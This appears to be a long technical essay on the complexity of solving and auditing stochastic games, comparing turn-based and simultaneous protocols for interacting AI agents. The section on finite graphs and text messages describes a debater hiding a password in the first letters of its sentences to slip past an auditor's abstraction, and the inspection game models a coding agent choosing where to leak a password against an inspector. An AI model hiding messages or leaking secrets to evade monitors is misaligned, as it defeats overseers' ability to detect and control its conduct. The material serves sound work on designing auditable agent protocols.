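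To remove a random position, the algorithm replaces it with an end state that pays an unknown amount x. Exactly one x fits, because the position's own odds give an expected payoff below x when x is too high and above x when it is too low. The algorithm then solves the smaller game with x left as a symbol. Whenever it has to compare two quantities that involve x, it solves the smaller game again with a number in place of x. Each random position therefore roughly squares the running time. The bound is N^O(2ᵏ), where N is about the number of positions and moves combined and k is the number of random positions. The exponent contains a factor of 8 with three random positions and 1,024 with ten.

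In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, posted on 28 November, Kalai (2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an optimal strategy in any zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, that is, any turn-based one. When the game has no random positions, the algorithm solves mean-payoff games in polynomial time. A known reduction extends this to parity games, which encode specifications such as "every request eventually gets an answer". In October, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) still listed polynomial time for such games among the consequences of a central open problem.

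None of this will speed up an auditor's software soon. Lu and colleagues adapt a search procedure from OpenAI's November paper on linear programming, and their bound on the number of probes it needs grows with the sixtieth power of the dimension. For a game with ten states, that factor is 10⁶⁰. People who solve real games will keep using methods such as repeated updating, which often finish quickly despite a bad worst case.

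### Simultaneous games with a discount factor

Simultaneous moves add the least difficulty in discounted games, where a designer using an ordinary discount rate can estimate the game's value without imposing turns. Each round of Shapley's update requires solving one small matrix game per state, which linear programming can do. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, about 1,375 updates reduce an error of 1 to less than one millionth.

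The number of updates grows as 1/γ, where γ = 1 − λ. If γ is 2⁻⁵⁰, reaching the same accuracy takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ updates, even though λ can be written in fifty binary digits. Complexity theorists measure running time against the number of digits in the input, so they classify the method as exponential.

Soleymani and Farina's algorithm avoids this cost. They look at any map f that takes a list of d numbers between 0 and 1 to another such list and brings any two lists closer by a factor of at least 1 − γ, where the distance between two lists is the largest difference in any position. This is a contraction in the ℓ∞ norm, and exactly one list, the fixed point, satisfies f(x) = x. For Shapley's update, d is the number of states and the fixed point is the list of their values. The algorithm gets within ε of it using at most

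(log 1/(γε)) to the power C log² d

arithmetic operations and evaluations of f, for some constant C.

The algorithm starts with a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, for each coordinate, it moves one of the two opposite faces inward by an eighth of the cube's side. At least one of the two faces is half a side or more from the fixed point, so the algorithm can always move a face without cutting the point off. About 104 rounds shrink a cube of side 1 to less than a millionth, however close λ is to 1. The hard part is working out which faces are safe to move. The algorithm solves two problems with at most half as many coordinates and combines the answers, but this gives a reliable choice only when the fixed point is extremely close to a face. It therefore takes a majority vote over many such choices, made on slightly different boxes, which is reliable whenever the point is within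 an eighth of a side of a face. Machine-learning researchers use the same technique, called boosting, to combine weak classifiers into an accurate one.

For simultaneous discounted games, this gives a quasi-polynomial approximation of the values whenever log(1/γ) is at most polynomial in the input length. That covers every discount factor written out as an ordinary fraction, including those exponentially close to 1. It does not cover factors that are doubly exponentially close, such as λ = 1 − 2^(−2ᴮ) with B given in the input, because log(1/γ) is then 2ᴮ and the bound becomes exponential in B. It also only approximates the values, whereas for turn-based games a close enough estimate determines them exactly.

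By late November, polynomial time had replaced quasi-polynomial time here as well. A lemma by Lu and colleagues gives an approximate fixed point of any map that never increases the ℓ∞ distance between points, in time polynomial in d and in the number of digits of accuracy. For a contraction with γ = 2⁻ᵇ, the proof gives a point close to the true fixed point in time polynomial in b as well. The lemma covers Shapley's update because the value of a matrix game never changes by more than the largest change in its entries. Soleymani and Farina had already pointed out that a polynomial algorithm for contractions would approximate the values of Shapley's games in polynomial time. So for a discounted game whose discount factor can be written out, imposing turns no longer improves the complexity class of estimating the game's values.

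### Simultaneous games without discounting

If an attacker can keep trying indefinitely, or the payoff is a long-run average, the game has no discount factor. A discounted game still gives nearly the same value if its discount factor λ is close enough to 1, but λ may have to be very close. For a game with ten states, two actions for each player, no chance moves and rewards of 0 or 1, the formula that Asadi and Chatterjee use gives λ = 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ for an error of about one in a million. A factor further from 1 may be enough in many games, but in Purgatory, where Lucifer can hold Dante for 10²⁵ years, almost any factor in everyday use would make Paradise worthless. The exponent b in Lu and colleagues' lemma is about a million for the ten-state game and grows exponentially with the number of states, so the lemma gives no polynomial algorithm here.

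Condon's kind of certificate fails too, because a good strategy may need probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space. A 2004 paper claimed to prove that the yes-or-no version of the problem is in NP ∩ coNP for any fixed error, but Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis pointed out in 2008 that the proof was wrong. In 2013, Søren Frederiksen and Peter Bro Miltersen avoided the exponential length by writing the probabilities in floating point, as a short number times a power of two. They still needed an NP oracle to check such a strategy, because checking it meant ruling out every table the opponent might use.

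Asadi and Chatterjee replace the oracle with a larger certificate. It contains a stationary strategy for each player in the discounted game. For each strategy, it also gives lower and upper bounds, at every state, on the payoff if the opponent responds as well as possible. The auditor fixes the strategy and applies one discounted update to each list of bounds. If no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises, the true payoffs lie between them, because further updates will also never lower a lower bound or raise an upper bound, and repeated updates converge to the true payoffs.

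Hide-or-run is small enough that we can show the check here. Getting home is worth 1 and being hit is worth 0. Suppose the runner runs with probability 0.01 in each round, λ is 0.99999, and the proposed lower bound on the value of the state behind the hill is 0.9899.

- If the thrower waits, the update gives 0.99999 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9899), which is about 0.98999.
- If the thrower throws, it gives 0.99999 × (0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1), which is also about 0.98999.

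Both are above 0.9899, so the runner secures at least 0.9899 against any plan the thrower could have, however long or complicated, and the auditor never has to list those plans.

This check works only with the discount factor. Without it, the runner could submit the strategy of never running and claim a lower bound of 1. If the thrower waits, the update returns a bound of 1 again, and if the thrower throws, the runner walks home and gets 1. The check would pass, although a patient thrower can keep this runner behind the hill forever. With any λ below 1, waiting lowers the bound from 1 to λ, and the check fails.

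The auditor also confirms that each strategy's bounds are at most ε/2 apart and that the two players' intervals overlap at every state. Player 1's strategy then guarantees Player 1 at least its lower bound, and Player 2's strategy limits Player 1 to at most its upper bound. The value of the game lies between these two bounds, which are within ε of each other. For n states and m actions, the update check requires at most 4nm inequalities, or 4,000 for a game with 100 states and ten actions.

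All this arithmetic has to be exact, so floating point won't work. The number ½ − 2^(−2¹⁰⁰), for example, has about 10³⁰ binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee write each number as a sum of a few signed powers of two, with the exponents in binary, so this number needs only two terms and little more than a hundred bits. Adding and multiplying such sums is easy. To compare two of them, the computer subtracts one from the other and merges terms with equal exponents. The difference then has the same sign as its largest remaining term, because that term is larger in magnitude than all the smaller ones combined.

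The longest part of their proof shows that short bounds always exist. True values such as 1/3 have no finite expression of this kind, and rounding each value separately can break the inequalities when two states have almost identical values. They therefore round the gaps between consecutive values. They shrink each gap slightly, and the lower gaps a little more than the higher ones, so that the rounded values are a convex function of the true ones. For a convex function, the average of the outputs is never below the output at the average, so the lower bounds remain valid after the update. The argument for the upper bounds is the mirror image.

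This result puts the estimate in TFNP and the yes-or-no version in NP ∩ coNP, provided the value isn't within ε of the threshold. It also covers simultaneous games with parity conditions. The classification of turn-based games stayed at NP ∩ coNP for 34 years, and that classification is good enough for some purposes. If a marketplace requires each vendor to prove a bound on what its agent can force, the vendor has to find the certificate, which may take a lot of computation, but the marketplace only has to check it. Whether a certificate can be found quickly is still an open problem for undiscounted simultaneous games, and this is the main case where taking turns still makes estimation easier in theory.

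Games that must end after a fixed number of stages avoid the problem. The auditor can work backwards from the end, solving one matrix game for each state and stage and rounding the result. The rounding errors add up without compounding, so an error of 10⁻⁹ per stage totals at most 10⁻⁶ over 1,000 stages. Most debates and negotiations between agents have a limit on rounds, so this case probably covers much of what designers need.

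Checking becomes harder still when moves stay secret for longer. In games where a player sees only part of the state, even approximating what strategies without memory can guarantee is at least as hard as every problem in NP and every problem in coNP. Asadi and Chatterjee can still provide short certificates if the opponent sees the state and the strategy's memory. A protocol that reveals both moves at the end of each round is therefore easier to audit than one that keeps a log private throughout.

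### One simultaneous choice can multiply

Exact thresholds are harder because a simultaneous game can have an irrational value even when all its probabilities are rational. Suppose that in hide-or-run, whenever the runner hides and the thrower waits, there is a 50% chance that night falls and the runner loses, and otherwise they play another round. If v is the value of the game, hiding from a waiting thrower is worth v/2. Solving the matrix game then gives v = 1/(2 − v/2), so v = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. In a turn-based game with rational probabilities, the value for reaching a target is always rational. Etessami and Yannakakis used square roots like this one to show in 2008 that the exact threshold problem is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM, which nobody had placed in NP.

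Asadi and Chatterjee strengthen this result to PosSLP, the problem of deciding which of two numbers is larger when each is given as a list of arithmetic operations starting from 1. Writing the numbers out to compare them is impractical, because a list of only thirty-one operations, adding 1 to itself and then squaring thirty times, gives a number with more than a billion binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee show that exact thresholds are at least as hard by building a small game that carries out the operations on its own values.

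The step that needs simultaneous moves is multiplication. Define a player's lead in a game as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing when both sides play optimally. Let A and B be two games in which Ada's leads over the Devil are x and y. They call Heads or Tails at the same time. Half the time, the calls decide the outcome directly, as in matching pennies. The other half of the time, play moves to A or B with equal odds. If Ada called Tails, they play A with their roles swapped, and if the Devil called Heads, they play B with their roles swapped. Her chances of winning are then:

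| | Devil calls Heads | Devil calls Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada calls Heads** | 3/4 + (x − y)/8 | 1/4 + (x + y)/8 |
| **Ada calls Tails** | 1/4 − (x + y)/8 | 3/4 − (x − y)/8 |

If Ada calls Heads with probability 1/2 + y/4, she wins with probability 1/2 + xy/16 whatever the Devil calls. The Devil can prevent her from doing better by calling Heads with probability 1/2 − x/4. Her lead in the combined game is therefore xy/8, the product of the two leads divided by 8. For x = 0.5 and y = 0.4, she calls Heads 60% of the time and wins 51.25% of the time, a lead of 0.5 × 0.4 / 8 = 0.025.

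The other operations are easier. Swapping the players' roles negates a lead, and tossing a fair coin between two games averages their leads. Together these give subtraction and addition. A lead lies between −1 and 1, so Asadi and Chatterjee represent each large integer as the ratio of the leads in two games. Each operation adds only a constant number of states. The final number is positive exactly when Ada's value in the last game is at least 1/2. A turn-based game has no state that can multiply two values determined by the rest of the game. A state where one player chooses takes the maximum or minimum of the next values, and a random state takes a fixed weighted average of them.

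The games in this proof are otherwise very simple. Every play ends after a bounded number of steps, each player has two actions, and the transitions can be deterministic because the players can generate coin tosses by playing matching pennies. An auditor could easily estimate the games' values by working backwards, but the estimate wouldn't show which side of the threshold a value is on. If the program starts with 1 and squares it twenty times, Ada's value is 1/2 + 2⁻³¹⁴⁵⁷²⁶, which differs from 1/2 at about the 947,000th decimal place. No designer has a reason to care about a difference that small, so the hardness of the exact problem is a weak argument for imposing turns.

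Asadi and Chatterjee give an upper bound by showing that the exact problem is in both ∃ℝ and co-∃ℝ. Their certificates are again a strategy with a list of bounds, but the bounds are arbitrary real numbers instead of short sums. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that questions of this type about real numbers lie in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE built by giving a polynomial-time computer repeated access to a subroutine that counts solutions. PosSLP was already known to lie in the counting hierarchy, so the upper and lower bounds for the exact threshold problem in simultaneous games both fall within it, though the problem's precise level is still open.

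### Writing down a good strategy

Knowing the value of every state is not always enough to play well, even with turns. Suppose the runner behind the hill has no thrower to worry about. Running leads home, which is worth 1, and hiding leads back to the same state, which is also worth 1. A runner who looks only at these values could hide forever. This can't happen in discounted games, where delay reduces the payoff. But for long-run averages, recovering good strategies from the values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, according to *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026). The new algorithms for turn-based games avoid this problem. Lu and colleagues' returns optimal tables along with the values, and the result that Kalai reports is about finding optimal strategies.

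In a simultaneous game, a certificate may contain a strategy that is useless in the original game, even though the discounted game has nearly the same value. In the Big Match, the certificate would have the predictor guess 1 with a small constant probability, as in the discounted game, and it would correctly show that the value is about 1/2. But this strategy guarantees nothing for the long-run average, because it ignores the picker's past choices.

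This problem doesn't arise for the attacker in a game about reaching a target. Discounting only makes a late arrival count for less, so the probability of reaching the target is at least the discounted payoff. An auditor who receives a certificate for such a game can therefore use the attacker's strategy unchanged. For example, the auditor can test a defence against it in simulation, if the attack doesn't depend on events too rare to simulate.

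### Finite graphs and text messages

All these algorithms and certificates take as input a finite graph that lists every state and action. Language models exchange text, and a message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. If the state is the transcript, one message from each side already leads to about 10⁹⁴⁰ states, and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in that number will never finish. Turn-taking doesn't make the problem smaller, because a turn-based model of a single exchange needs a separate state for every possible opening message. A simultaneous model instead has one matrix with about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows and as many columns.

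Most of these messages are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Software can also have too many states to list, even when each state is easy to describe. Forty files, each either locked or unlocked, have 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion.

The auditor therefore has to work with an abstraction. The auditor might sort a debater's messages into eight kinds, such as conceding a point, citing evidence or attacking the last claim, and let the state record only the round number and the last pair of messages. Ten rounds then give 640 states, each with an eight-by-eight matrix game, and a laptop can solve them all almost instantly. The turn-based version has about 5,000 more states but simpler arithmetic, and it is just as easy to solve, so the difference between the complexity classes hardly matters at this size.

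The computed value is a guarantee about the eight kinds of message. It holds for the actual debate only if messages of the same kind have the same consequences. For example, a debater can cite evidence while spelling out a password in the first letters of its sentences. If the abstraction groups this message with all other citations, the value won't account for the leak, whether or not the agents take turns.

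## Does turn-taking help when there are many agents or interests are mixed?

In a marketplace with ten agents, or a negotiation in which both sides want a deal, a zero-sum value doesn't predict what will happen. An auditor can still calculate what one agent could guarantee itself if all the others worked against it, because that is a two-player zero-sum question. But the answer may show only that the buyers could drive a seller's profit to zero, not whether any buyer has a reason to. To predict what self-interested agents will do, the auditor has to look for equilibria. Taking turns makes equilibria much easier to find in some games and no easier in others.

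### Working backwards from the last turn

Suppose a writing agent can either publish a report immediately or send it to a reviewing agent first. Publishing immediately is worth 2 to the writer and 0 to the reviewer. If the writer sends the report for review, the reviewer can check it carefully, which is worth 3 to the writer and 1 to the reviewer, or skim it, which is worth 1 to the writer and 2 to the reviewer. The reviewer would skim, so the writer does better to publish immediately.

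Game theorists call this method backward induction. *Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels, 2010) credits Harold Kuhn with showing in 1950 that it finds a pure equilibrium in every finite game with visible moves, however many players there are. Each step only picks the largest number from a list, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree. If future payoffs depend only on the current state and round, one calculation per state and round is enough. For 100 states, five actions and 1,000 rounds, that means comparing about 500,000 options.

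The equilibrium need not be good. Here, both agents would have preferred a careful review to immediate publication. There may also be more than one equilibrium. If skimming were worth 1 to the reviewer instead of 2, the reviewer would have no preference, and the writer's best choice would depend on how the reviewer broke the tie.

### One simultaneous stage

When agents choose simultaneously, backward induction still works, but each step requires finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game. If the agents' interests are mixed, finding one is PPAD-complete even for two players.

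PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its standard problem, End of the Line, can be pictured as a town with 2ⁿ junctions, each with at most one road in and at most one road out, where a short program computes where the roads lead. You start at a junction with a road out but none in. A line has two ends, so there must be at least one other dead end, and the task is to find one. You could follow the road, but that might take 2ⁿ steps, and nobody knows a method that always takes polynomial time. PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to this one, and the PPAD-complete problems are the hardest of them. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that finding any other end is PPAD-complete, but finding the end of the line you started on is PSPACE-complete.

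*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) reports that, in games with a fixed number of rounds, finding an equilibrium takes polynomial time when players take turns but is PPAD-complete when they move simultaneously. This is the clearest mathematical argument for imposing turns on agents with mixed interests.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the problem only somewhat easier. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For two players, the best polynomial-time guarantee is about 0.31, so an agent could still gain nearly a third of the payoff range by deviating. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) shows that below some fixed error, finding an approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial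 time, which matches the best known algorithm. This assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that End of the Line takes roughly exponential time. Under the same hypothesis, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed error below 1, there is some fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve that error.

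Two recent preprints, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's Claude, report refutations of the original Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about the logic problem 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues point out that the reported algorithms remove only a polylogarithmic factor from the exponent, which PPAD-ETH in its original form already allows.

These results describe what happens as the matrix grows. If two agents have five actions each, an auditor can go through every pair of action sets that the agents might mix over. Each agent has 31 non-empty sets, which makes 961 pairs, and a small linear program can check each pair. A laptop could do this for every state in every round. PPAD-hardness is therefore a reason to impose turns only if the agents have many actions or many agents act at once.

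### Ten agents choosing at once

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions if they all act at once, but only five options at each step if one agent acts at a time. *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) focuses on the table that lists the next state for every state and joint action. With 100 states, this table has almost a billion rows if all ten agents act at once, but only 500 if one agent acts in each state.

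However, the second table describes a different system. If the original outcome depends on all ten choices, a protocol that collects them one at a time has to store the earlier ones. When the last agent moves, there are 5⁹ possible histories, and the whole round has about 2.4 million decision points. Turn-taking has then moved most of the joint choices from the actions into the states. It makes the model much smaller only if the system can discard most of each history, for example because each agent's action takes effect immediately and the next agent needs only the result.

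A simultaneous system also has a short description if most details don't affect the outcome. If the outcome depends only on how many agents chose each action, there are only 1,001 cases. Rajasekaran and Vardi point out that most practical systems have simple rules like this, and that programmers normally write a short program to compute the next state instead of listing every case. Their model therefore uses a logic circuit instead of a table. This shortens the description without changing who moves when, but an algorithm that has to unfold the circuit must still process every combination.

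They also criticise how researchers have used turn-based models to avoid large tables. Researchers often prove that a problem is no harder than a certain complexity class for simultaneous games, then use a turn-based game to prove that it is at least that hard. The second proof may depend on the turn-based game's small table. The same example could be exponentially longer if it were written out as a simultaneous game with many agents, and the proof would no longer work.

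Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025) tried a compromise in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, in which at most b agents act in any state. Setting b = 1 gives a turn-based game. If each agent has five actions, two agents acting together have 25 joint actions and three have 125, so the 100-state table would have 2,500 or 12,500 rows. A designer with ten agents could let them act in five pairs, which takes half as many steps as single turns and never requires solving a game larger than five-by-five.

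The 2025 paper is about checking a proposed equilibrium, where turns turn out to help less. The auditor receives a strategy for each agent, written as a small machine with its own memory, and a number of rounds. There are two versions of the task:

- Checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which must be an equilibrium from every point in the game, is in PSPACE. This holds even if all the agents act at once.
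- Checking an ordinary Nash equilibrium is EXP-complete, even if only one agent acts in each state.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is easier to verify than an ordinary equilibrium, even though it is the stronger kind. The auditor can check, in each situation separately, whether an agent would gain by changing one action. An ordinary equilibrium may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out, so the auditor has to work out an agent's best complete deviation step by step.

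Part of the difficulty comes from writing the number of rounds in binary, since 1,000,000 takes only twenty binary digits to write but requires a million steps. The number of joint memory states also grows exponentially with the number of agents, whether or not they take turns. Ten machines with five memory states each have 9,765,625 joint states.

### Games with no last round

Backward induction needs a last round. To see what happens without one, suppose Alice and Bob share a machine that one of them holds at a time. In each round, the holder keeps it or passes it on, with these payoffs:

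| | Alice receives | Bob receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice holds it and keeps it** | 1 | 0 |
| **Alice holds it and passes it** | 0 | 3 |
| **Bob holds it and keeps it** | 3 | 1 |
| **Bob holds it and passes it** | 0 | 0 |

The discount factor λ is 0.75, and each agent follows a stationary strategy. If Bob always keeps the machine, Alice should pass it to him, because she then receives 3 in every later round. But if Alice always passes, Bob should pass it back so that she can pass it to him again. If Bob always passes, Alice gets nothing by passing and should keep it. And if Alice always keeps it, Bob should keep it too, in which case Alice should pass again.

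So although only one agent chooses in each state and every move is visible, no pair of pure stationary strategies is an equilibrium from both starting positions. This could not happen in a zero-sum game with turns. The best responses go in a circle, as in matching pennies, because Alice wants to do the opposite of Bob, while Bob wants to do the same as Alice. In the only stationary equilibrium, Alice passes with probability 2/3 and Bob with probability 5/12. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) credits Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman with a simple example of this kind.

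If the game has a last round, backward induction gives a pure equilibrium, but the agents' choices depend on how many rounds are left:

| Rounds left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | keeps | keeps | passes | passes | keeps |
| **Bob** | keeps | passes | passes | keeps | keeps |

The choices never settle on one pair, however many rounds we add, because that pair would be a pure stationary equilibrium and none exists.

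Hardness proofs connect many of these circular dependencies into a circuit. Each state stands for a wire, and the probability that the player who moves there picks action 1 is the signal on that wire. In a NOT gate, for instance, Alice chooses between a fixed payoff of 1/2 and moving to a state where Bob's action determines her payoff. If Bob usually picks the action that gives her a high payoff, she moves there, and if he usually picks the other, she takes the fixed payoff. Her choice is therefore the opposite of his signal. Because the gates feed into one another in loops, the signals can't be calculated one gate at a time. A stationary equilibrium has to satisfy all the gates at once, and finding signals that do this is PPAD-hard.

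In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang prove that this hardness holds even for turn-based games with two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed permitted error. Jin and colleagues independently prove a version with many players, in which each player controls one state and receives rewards in at most four states. Hansen and Nie simplify the two-player proof and show that the problem is hard for any permitted error below about 0.0006. They also show that finding an exact two-player equilibrium is in PPAD, so taking turns limits how hard the two-player problem can be. With three players, the only stationary equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, and with four, finding one exactly is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM.

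Daskalakis and colleagues' proof for a fixed error depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture if the equilibrium only has to hold from the game's actual starting point, instead of from every state. The conjecture is that the circuit problem remains hard even if a solution may violate a small fixed fraction of the gates. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof, but still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that the conjecture's various forms are equivalent, including the one that Daskalakis and colleagues assumed, so a proof of any of them would make this part of their result unconditional.

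How much this matters depends on why the designer wants stationary strategies. An agent that is allowed to use a clock can treat the endless game as a long finite one. With λ = 0.99, the rounds after the first 459 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the auditor can ignore them and apply backward induction to the first 459. Jin and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time for turn-based games unless λ is extremely close to 1. The drawbacks are that an auditor has to read 459 tables instead of one, and the agents must agree on what round it is.

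Jin and colleagues also identify a class of endless turn-based games that is easy to solve. If each player receives rewards in only one state, which that player controls, and those rewards are all positive or all negative, there is a pure stationary equilibrium that a computer can find in polynomial time. Alice and Bob's game doesn't meet this condition because each is rewarded for what the other does.

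### Giving the agents a shared signal

Agents that move simultaneously can also avoid PPAD-hardness by coordinating. Ummels uses the example of two people who want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 if both choose Bach, 1 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and 0 each if they split up. In the equilibrium where each randomises independently, they get 2/3 each on average. If they choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, they average 1.5 each.

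The coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that a shared random device recommends an action to each agent, and no agent would gain by deciding to ignore the recommendation before seeing it. An agent that ignored the coin and always went to hear Bach would get only 1 on average. The conditions for such an equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming can find one in polynomial time. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, an auditor can work backwards from the last round, solving one linear program for each state and round.

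Turn-taking removes this escape. When only Alice chooses in a state, a recommendation to Bob has no effect there, so the device has nothing to correlate. A private coin for Alice would work just as well, and an equilibrium in which everyone uses private coins is a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues use this to extend their result. A general method for finding stationary coarse correlated equilibria would also find the Nash equilibria of turn-based games, which are PPAD-hard to find.

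Endless games can be hard to solve with stationary strategies even when players move simultaneously. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis et al., 2026) studies games in which two players move at the same time and both affect the rewards, but only one affects the next state. The players' choices can be correlated here, so the argument about turns doesn't apply, yet finding a stationary equilibrium is still PPAD-complete with just two actions per player. The difficulty disappears if the players draw one shared random seed at the start and use it throughout the game, but not if they draw a fresh signal in each state by a fixed rule.

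A clock also helps, and it even makes learning feasible when nobody knows the rules of the game. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm and a bound on the number of trial games it needs. The bound depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has, so ten agents with five actions each contribute a factor of 5 instead of 9,765,625. It also grows with the tenth power of the number of rounds and the third power of the number of states. With ten rounds, ten states and a permitted error of 0.1, it is about 5 × 10¹⁶ trial games, before constants and logarithms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that the agents need the shared randomness when they run, not only during training.

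### Asking for a particular equilibrium

An auditor usually wants to know about more than one equilibrium. Even if one is harmless, the agents might settle into another in which one of them is certain to obtain the password.

No algorithm can decide, for every turn-based game with many players and no limit on its length, whether the game has a Nash equilibrium in which a given player wins with probability 1. Ummels, in work done partly with Dominik Wojtczak, proved this for games in which chance affects some moves and each player wins if play reaches one of that player's target states and loses otherwise. The proof turns any program for a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can still run any algorithm, into such a game. An algorithm that answered the question for every game would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

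The undecidability result requires chance, several players with separate goals, and play of unlimited length, and it allows strategies to depend on the history. It doesn't apply to the problem of finding just any equilibrium. The question remains undecidable if players are restricted to pure strategies, or to finite memory with no bound on its size. If strategies must be stationary, the question is decidable but still hard. *Existential Theory of the Reals Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2020) places questions about such equilibria in turn-based games among the hardest in ∃ℝ. Without discounting, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (Hansen, 2019) gives an example with only two players, who take turns and each want to stay within their own set of safe states.

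Many auditors reduce the problem to two sides by asking whether a group of agents could punish anyone who deviates, but the group may then have several goals. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) studies goals that combine two kinds of requirement: that something happen with probability 1, or that it happen with positive probability. If the player must meet every requirement, one side always has a winning strategy, and deciding which side is PSPACE-complete. If the goal uses both kinds of requirement and joins them with both "and" and "or", sometimes neither side has a winning strategy, even when they take turns.

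Matching pennies shows how this can happen. A coin toss picks either Ada or the Devil to say Heads or Tails. Ada wins if both players' strategies have some chance of saying Heads, or if neither does. Only one player speaks, so nobody hides a move. But whatever Ada's strategy is, the Devil has one that beats it, and vice versa. Showing each player the other's moves doesn't help, because the winning condition depends on what the players might have done.

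### Few rounds, few movers, opposed interests

The table below shows how hard it is to find an equilibrium if a small error is allowed. It measures difficulty relative to the length of the full list of states and joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents that move at once. The third and fourth rows assume a discount factor that isn't extremely close to 1. The entry for two players with opposed interests who take turns relies on the polynomial-time algorithm that Kalai reported in November 2026.

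| Game | With turns | Simultaneous, independent choices | Simultaneous, shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players with opposed interests | Polynomial | Polynomial with a fixed number of rounds or a discount factor | No signal needed |
| Mixed interests, fixed number of rounds | Polynomial | PPAD-complete | Polynomial |
| Mixed interests, endless, strategies may use a clock | Polynomial | PPAD-hard | Polynomial |
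| Mixed interests, endless, stationary strategies | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

Opposed interests help because each side can plan for the worst without having to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind. This requires two sides. With more players, payoffs that add up to zero are not enough. Any two-player game with mixed interests can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who has no choices and receives minus the total of the other two payoffs, but the equilibria remain exactly as hard to find.

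A fixed number of rounds, or a clock, makes backward induction possible, and taking turns then reduces each step to a simple comparison. Without a clock, taking turns does not change whether the problem is PPAD-complete. Each step also stays small when few agents move at once, and two or three are usually few enough if each has only a handful of actions. A designer with a fixed number of rounds and a short list of actions can therefore let agents act in pairs, or give them a shared signal, and still calculate an equilibrium.

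## Can a simultaneous protocol be analysed as if moves alternated?

A designer can keep a protocol simultaneous and still use turn-based analysis to check it. When two sides have opposed interests, an auditor can calculate what one side achieves if it moves first in every round and the other sees its move, and what it achieves if the order is reversed. The value of the simultaneous game lies between the two results. These bounds are often enough to answer the auditor's question.

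### An inspection game

Suppose a coding agent may try to leak a password, either in the code it writes or in its messages to other agents. A leak in one leaves some traces in the other, but an inspector has time to read only the code or only the messages. The table gives the inspector's payoff, which is the probability of catching the leak.

| | Leak in the code | Leak in the messages |
|---|---|---|
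| **Inspector reads the code** | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **Inspector reads the messages** | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the inspector moves first and the agent sees the choice, the agent takes the safer route. Reading the code then catches the leak with probability 0.4 and reading the messages with probability 0.5, so the inspector reads the messages. If the agent moves first and the inspector sees its route, the agent uses the messages and the inspector catches the leak with probability 0.8.

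Now suppose neither sees the other's choice, and the inspector reads the code with probability p. The inspector catches a leak in the code with probability 0.5 + 0.4p and a leak in the messages with probability 0.8 − 0.4p. The smaller of these probabilities is largest at p = 0.375, where both equal 0.65. The agent can limit the inspector's chance of success to 0.65 by choosing each route half the time, so 0.65 is the value of the game.

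The same ordering holds for any zero-sum table Z, where Player 1 picks the row a and Player 2 the column b:

max over a of min over b of Z(a, b) ≤ val(Z) ≤ min over b of max over a of Z(a, b).

An inspector who always reads the messages gets at least 0.5, even if the agent knows this in advance. Hiding the choice only takes options away from the agent, so the simultaneous value can't be lower than 0.5. The same argument applied to the agent gives the upper bound. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) makes the general point that moving first in a zero-sum game can only be a disadvantage, because a player who moves second can always do what it would have done if it had moved first.

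The inspector does worse only if the action itself is visible. An inspector who announces "I read the code with probability 0.375" and then keeps the draw secret still gets 0.65. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter when players can choose probabilities and the second player sees only the first player's probabilities.

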